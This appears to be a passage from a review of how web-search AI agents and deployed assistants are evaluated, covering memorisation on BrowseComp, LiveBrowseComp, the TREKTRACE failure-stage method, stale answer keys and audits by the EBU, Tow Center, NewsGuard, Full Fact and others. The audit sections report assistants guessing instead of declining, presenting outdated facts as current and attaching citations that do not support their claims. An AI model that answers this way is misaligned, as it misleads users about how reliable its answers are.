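#### Memory on the older benchmark

With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions, the highest share among six models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, 20.4%. These figures count a question as correct if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax's average accuracy on a single attempt could therefore have been as low as

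44.5% / 4 ≈ 11.1%,

if it got each of those questions right only once. Even so, a high BrowseComp score clearly owes something to memory.

The researchers then used BrowseComp-Plus and removed from the index every document that supported an answer. The agents could search normally, but they found only irrelevant documents and documents that looked relevant but didn't contain the answer. The table again counts the best of four attempts.

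| Model | No search | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

Every model did worse with this search than with none. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and abandon correct ones when they find no support. An agent should keep a well-founded belief when a search finds nothing. But an agent that declines to give an answer it cannot support also scores zero here, and many users would prefer a refusal to a guess. A tester would have to count refusals and wrong answers separately to tell caution from confusion.

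Agents also often failed to use good evidence when searching the ordinary version of the index. After an agent retrieved a supporting document, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

#### Questions on facts under 90 days old

To make models rely less on memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before they built the benchmark. They took the facts from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. They excluded widely reported events because updates can quickly add these to a model's knowledge. They also excluded answers that might change within the period.

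Human writers combined each recent fact with older clues to form a question. Reviewers then checked that the answer was unique and that no earlier page could replace the recent evidence. Three people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped any that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes.

Without search, every model scored below 2%. The table compares the scores with search, as averages over four attempts.

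| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
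| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The paper describes the loss as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores show losses of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score but overtook five models on the new questions. With 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

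LiveBrowseComp's questions do not seem to be harder for people than BrowseComp's. A separate group of people solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% of a sample from LiveBrowseComp, in similar amounts of time. This supports the view that agents did worse on LiveBrowseComp because they could not rely on memory. Part of the drop could also come from retrieval, because new and little-known pages may be harder for an agent to find, whereas a person can browse a sports or film database directly.

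### Tracing a failure to its stage

A benchmark score shows how often an agent fails but not why. TREKTRACE, a program by Hu and colleagues, assigns each failure to a stage by examining the saved run and then asking the same model again with different evidence. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the agent retrieved the pages known to support the answer. If some are missing, look for the same information in its other results.
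2. If the information is absent, judge the agent's queries. If they did not target the right subject, period or fact, label it a query failure. If they did, label it a retrieval failure.
3. Whatever the result so far, ask the model again with only the supporting pages. If it still fails, label it an interpretation failure.
4. If it succeeds, ask once more with the supporting pages and the original results together. If it now fails, label it a distraction failure.

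Suppose an agent searches for "Easton ferry monthly pass price", finds three travel guides and answers $80. The query was reasonable, but the results did not include the operator's page, so this is a retrieval failure. When the model receives only the operator's page, it answers $92, but when it receives the guides as well, it answers $80 again. The run therefore also has a distraction failure, and a better search service alone would not have corrected the answer.

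If the agent had the evidence and both reruns succeed, the original failure may have been due to chance. Each rerun happens only once, so chance can also produce a false label. Two reviewers who checked the program's labels for 94 cases agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.930, where 1 is perfect agreement), though reviewing labels that had already been assigned may have made agreement more likely.

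#### What the failures were

Hu and colleagues applied the program to TREKBENCH-WILD, a set of 144 English questions about fast-changing facts. It contains 49 questions from FreshQA, 64 from SealQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a benchmark of multi-step searches. In their 2026 test, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 64.6%.

For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the analysed failures involved misused evidence (interpretation or distraction), and 27.8% involved a query or retrieval failure. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The categories overlap because one failure can have two labels. The counts below follow from these percentages and the published significance tests.

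| Stage of failure | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Misused evidence only | 13 | 20 |
| Query or retrieval only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |
| Total analysed | 18 | 26 |

Distraction caused most of the misuse of evidence, though interpretation failures became more common on harder questions. The shares are uncertain because there were so few cases. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 88.9% runs from about 67% to 97%.

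The grader marked 43 of GPT-5.4's answers wrong, but the table includes only 18. The researchers had excluded cases in which the answer key or the grader was at fault, which may account for much of the difference.

#### Why studies blame different stages

Hu and colleagues conclude that misused evidence, not retrieval, is the main bottleneck for leading models when facts change quickly. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Doctor-RAG* that failures on 500 HotpotQA questions came from various sources, with no dominant cause, although Hu and colleagues cite the paper as a contrasting case that blames retrieval. A clearer contrast is the test on government information described earlier, in which most errors occurred because the model never searched or did not retrieve the right page.

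Such differences may arise partly because researchers label failures differently. Jiao and colleagues record only the earliest error, so a run with a bad search and a later misreading is labeled only as a search failure. TREKTRACE records both errors. However, labeling cannot explain the result for GPT-5.4, because 13 of its 18 failures would still be misused evidence if only the earliest error counted.

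The choice of questions probably matters more. Nearly half of TREKBENCH-WILD comes from SealQA, whose questions were chosen for their misleading search results, so distraction is partly built into the test. For a question about an obscure public service, there may be only one useful page and little to contradict it, so the main difficulty is finding that page.

The agents differ too. The two agents in the stage analysis were strong models with high reasoning effort and good search tools. Jiao and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models on HotpotQA and similar benchmarks, whose facts do not change. When search is better, misused evidence accounts for a larger share of the failures, as the earlier comparison of short and long searches suggested.

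Other research finds less distraction. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, two of which were needed for the answer. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B did about as well with all 18 as with only those two. The questions concerned Wikipedia facts and invented news events, and the test did not focus on old and new versions of the same fact.

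Their experiment also shows that the distraction label does not distinguish a model that was misled by the wrong page from one that overlooked the right page. When they told models which two documents to use, accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points on Wikipedia questions whose evidence was in the last third of the prompt. A developer can rerun distraction failures with the right page pointed out. If that corrects the answer, the agent may need a shorter or better-ordered list of results.

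A failure label is useful only if it leads to a suitable repair. Jiao and colleagues trained a model to diagnose each failed run, then changed only the faulty part, for example by rewriting a query or reasoning again from the same documents. With Qwen3-8B and a standard search agent, this corrected an average of 21.8% of failures across three benchmarks, compared with 12.2% for restarting the run.

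### Answer keys that expire

An answer key can go out of date, like an index. If a tester wrote the ferry question in October, the key lists $80, and an agent that correctly answers $92 in November loses a point. Hu and colleagues reviewed failures on TREKBENCH-WILD and found that 86% of the answer-key errors came from this kind of change. The answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the page cited as evidence no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

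Expired answer keys also reward outdated answers, so a better agent can get a lower score. If 10 of 100 keys were out of date, an agent that always gave the current answer would score 90%, while one that worked from an index as old as the keys could score 100%.

Benchmark designers handle answers that change over time in different ways. Pham and colleagues recorded the year each SealQA answer last changed and a date for checking it again, and they left out facts that change too often. For the FreshQA and SealQA questions, Hu and colleagues told the agent to answer as of a stated year. This keeps an old answer key valid, but it tests whether the agent can reconstruct a past state of affairs rather than find the current one.

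LiveNewsBench and LiveBrowseComp keep their answer keys from going out of date by choosing facts that should not change. They therefore test whether an agent can find something new, but not whether it can recognise that a newer fact has replaced an older one. A developer worried about stale answers also needs questions about changing facts, and must keep the answers to those questions up to date.

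For each such question, the developer should store the answer, the date from which it applies, a copy of the supporting page and the date of the next check. Before a test, someone should look up any answer due for review. Afterwards, a person should check the answers marked wrong, since errors in the answer key will account for some of them. They should also check a sample of those marked right, because an outdated answer that matches an outdated key will otherwise go unnoticed.

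## Reading audits of deployed assistants

Outside auditors of ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cannot freeze the search results, as a developer can, and usually see only the question, the answer and its citations. Audits are still the best evidence of the answers the public receives. Their headline error rates range from 11% to more than 60%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

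### What an error rate depends on

The choice of questions can affect an error rate more than the choice of assistant. Suppose that an assistant gives the right ferry fare 95% of the time when the fare has stayed the same for a year, and 60% of the time when it has just changed. If one question in ten concerns a recent change, the error rate is

(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 8.5%.

If half the questions do, the same assistant has an error rate of 22.5%.

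Desmarais (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that popular chatbots gave false information in one in three answers. The figure came from NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, and applies only to prompts about provably false claims, not to ordinary questions.

An audit's results also depend on the product and date, because a company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name, and the free, paid and API versions may search differently. An "error" may be a false statement, a true statement that the cited page does not support, or an answer with no source. An error rate alone does not show whether people would do better with an ordinary search engine.

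### Finding the source of a quotation

The highest of these error rates comes from an unusual task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong and generally guessed when they should have declined to answer.

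The Tow Center's test measured how well the tools could identify a particular article from an excerpt, not how often they got facts wrong. Some of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, so a tool that respected the block might have been unable to read the article. The Tow Center used only excerpts for which Google listed the original article in its first three results. The articles the tools missed were therefore easy to find, but this selection also meant that Google was certain to pass the same test.

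The tools included Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3, both long since replaced, but people still cite the result as evidence about AI citations in general. For example, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that AI citations routinely fail to support the text they accompany, which is a different problem from failing to identify a quotation.

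### Common questions about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested more typical questions, which came from real audience searches and were not selected for difficulty. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

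At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. This figure includes poor sourcing (31% of answers), inaccuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and other faults. It also pools results from four assistants, one of which did very badly while the other three did better.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
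| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. On accuracy alone, the four assistants were nearly equal, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

Outdated information was one of the most common inaccuracies. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died on 21 April. A Copilot answer with this error also gave the date of his death. In a different answer, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006.

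The test conditions differed from everyday use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test. The reviewers worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. The organisers tried to limit bias by using shared definitions and checking every significant problem a second time.

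The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, the margin of error for this fall would be about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, is smaller than its margin of error of about 7 points.

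Other changes between the rounds make the trend harder to interpret. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some improvement. But the second round had fewer questions about rapidly developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the results in October 2025. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the study regularly. No later round seems to have appeared.

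### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models on fresher news. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from the BBC's services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day in each language, each about a specific detail such as a number, a place or a quotation. Six models with web search then answered all 2,100 questions.

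Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have helped it, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is little evidence that it is more accurate.

The multiple-choice format makes these scores higher than they would be in conversation. On one day in April, the researchers asked the models the same questions with and without the five options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which model graded the answers.

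On the English questions, switching off search reduced accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Without it, the models still answered 51% to 61% correctly, by guessing or by inferring the answer from what they had learned in training.

#### Causes of the errors

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories by majority vote. The table combines the five categories in which a model had evidence but misused it.

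| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Found a relevant page with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Misused the evidence | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% | 1.1% |

The researchers conclude that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. But the model writes the queries and selects the pages, so a retrieval failure may still be caused by the model. The error categories are also uncertain, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

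Some answers in the second row may not have been wrong. A BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12% for a different scope and period. A model that used the English figure lost the point. In another case, the answer key was based on an article that gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, although the standard figure of 4,096 km matched a different option.

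#### The gap in Hindi

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English page on the same subject instead. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Poor indexing of Hindi pages is a likely cause of the gap, but the test did not isolate it. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which were difficult in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Users in India might therefore see a smaller gap.

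### False premises and false claims

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test the effect, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 English questions. In one case, an article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in a political plan. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, so the correct answer was "insufficient information", not 53%.

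| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. The researchers checked whether each model mentioned the error in its reasoning, which a user might not read. Grok sometimes chose the right answer without mentioning the error, while Claude often mentioned it and still chose a wrong option.

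These figures show what a carefully planted mistake can do, but they don't measure how often assistants mislead people who misremember something. The sample was small and covered only English questions from four days. Some users would have found the answer "53%" useful despite the wrong attribution.

In an analysis published on 28 August, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) questioned chatbots about false claims already in circulation, including some about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images. It did so both before and after its own fact checks appeared, and several models repeated misinformation at both stages. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in total.

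Comparing the date of an error with the date of the fact check helps to show whether the web lacked a correction or the assistant failed to use one. If the error came before the fact check, there may have been no reliable page contradicting the claim. If it came afterwards, a correction was already online, but it may not have reached the search index or ranked high enough for the model to see it.

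With questions about false claims, the treatment of refusals can also distort a trend. According to EBU, NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The title of NewsGuard's report describes the rate of false answers as nearly doubling over that year, to 35%, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 18%. As a share of the prompts that the chatbots actually answered, the earlier rate was about

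18 / (100 − 31) ≈ 26%.

By this measure, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Users received nearly twice as many false answers, but much of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

### Answers that change overnight

Most auditors ask each question once, so they cannot distinguish an occasional mistake from a permanent one. For its newer benchmark, Full Fact puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. The benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, which range from simple facts to UK voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers compared the chatbots' answers with prepared ones.

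Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, an example of the missing-scope problem described earlier. A chatbot could answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, and in one case a model failed to give a coherent answer.

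Such inconsistency affects whether users can catch errors. Suppose one assistant answers each of 20 questions correctly on 90% of days, while another always answers the same 18 correctly and the other two incorrectly. Both have an error rate of 10%, but asking again the next day would often expose the first assistant's mistakes and never the second's.

Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers, but the sample contains only 22 different questions. If the chatbot answers about 90% of such questions correctly, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be roughly 13 percentage points.

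### Claims the cited pages do not support

An audit can also check whether an answer agrees with its own citations. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

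The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine. This does not mean that one claim in nine was false:

- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, which may be true although none of its sources mentioned AXS.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. One overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.
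- The cited pages disagreed with one another about the remaining 1.4%.

The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%, partly because the researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported because their source pages had changed. In the climate category, which was mostly weather queries, only 48.2% of claims matched their sources, because the forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers copied the pages.

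The same data give a much higher figure when the unit is a whole answer. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims occurred independently, an overview with 13 claims, the average number, would contain at least one with probability

1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 0.78.

The observed figure is lower partly because unsupported claims tend to occur together. Even so, the rates of one claim in nine and more than half of answers describe the same overviews.

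The sample also differs from ordinary searches. About half the queries were about sports, and only 278 were about health. The cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, the highest share of any category, but that figure comes from just 74 overviews.

Auditors also have to decide how to treat statements that have no citation. *Does the Citation Matter?* identified 24,060 statements in AI Overviews on medical questions but could score only 12,175. It reported uncited statements separately and set aside statements that an unreadable page might have supported. Xu and colleagues compared every claim with all the pages the overview cited, so a claim could count as supported even if Google had attached no citation to it.

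The unsupported statements in the medical audit included an overview's advice that a parent keep their child awake after a bump to the head. None of the cited pages recommended this. The harm from such an error depends on whether the reader checks the advice.

### What users reward

Evidence from the platform Search Arena suggests that users do not notice weak citations. Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from users who chose the better of two answers, drawn from 13 anonymous models with web search. They then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning.

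Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Users therefore rewarded an irrelevant citation almost as much as a good one, and showed no sign of penalising a contradictory one. They may not have opened the links. The study shows only correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations could have been better in other ways. The votes also reflect personal preference rather than accuracy. When experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

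How often an assistant cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% of its answers and came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited one in 97.8% and came fifth. Yet around half of AI users in a September 2025 survey of UK adults for Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* said they trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent, rising to two-thirds of frequent users.

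### Comparing the audits

The table shows how little the headline figures have in common.

| Audit | Questions | Test date | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Excerpts from news articles | Early 2025 | Failing to identify the article | Over 60% of queries |
| EBU | Common audience questions | May and June 2025 | A significant fault of any kind | 45% of answers |
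| NewsGuard | Provably false claims | August 2025 | A wrong answer about the claim | 35% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Details from that day's BBC articles | February 2026 | Choosing the wrong option | 11.9% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending Google queries | March and April 2026 | No support in the cited pages | 11.0% of claims |

The rates fall steadily over time, but this is not good evidence that assistants improved. The closest comparison is between the EBU's 20% for significant inaccuracies and the 11.9% error rate in the BBC news test, which used multiple-choice questions. Without the answer options, the models got 29% to 30% wrong, which is more than the EBU found. This doesn't show that assistants got worse either, because the test required an exact detail from a recent article, while the EBU's reviewers counted only inaccuracies that could materially mislead a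 reader.

The audits also differed in access to sources. The EBU's members lifted their blocks on AI crawlers, while Suzgun and colleagues tested models under the BBC's normal restrictions. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, probably in part because their developers treat such restrictions differently. The models could still find many of the answers in other sources.

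The audits' findings are more consistent on the kinds of error than on how often they occur. The EBU and Full Fact both found assistants presenting outdated information as current. Assistants also rarely decline questions they cannot answer, which the Tow Center described as a general weakness. The EBU recorded only 17 refusals to 3,113 questions.

None of the audits shows conclusively which part of a system failed. Suzgun and colleagues came closest, but they worked mainly from the models' answers and citations, without a complete record of what each search service had returned. Gemini's citations were redirect links that a program could not trace to the original pages. Suzgun and colleagues' finding that retrieval caused most errors may also reflect their questions, many of which depended on a detail in a single local story.

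None of the audits measured how well people would do with an ordinary search engine on the same questions. Suzgun and colleagues wanted a human comparison but could not arrange one quickly enough for same-day news. A fair test would give people the same questions on the same day, with a time limit, and grade their answers by the same rules. It would also record how long they took, since some users might accept a few more errors to get an answer in seconds.
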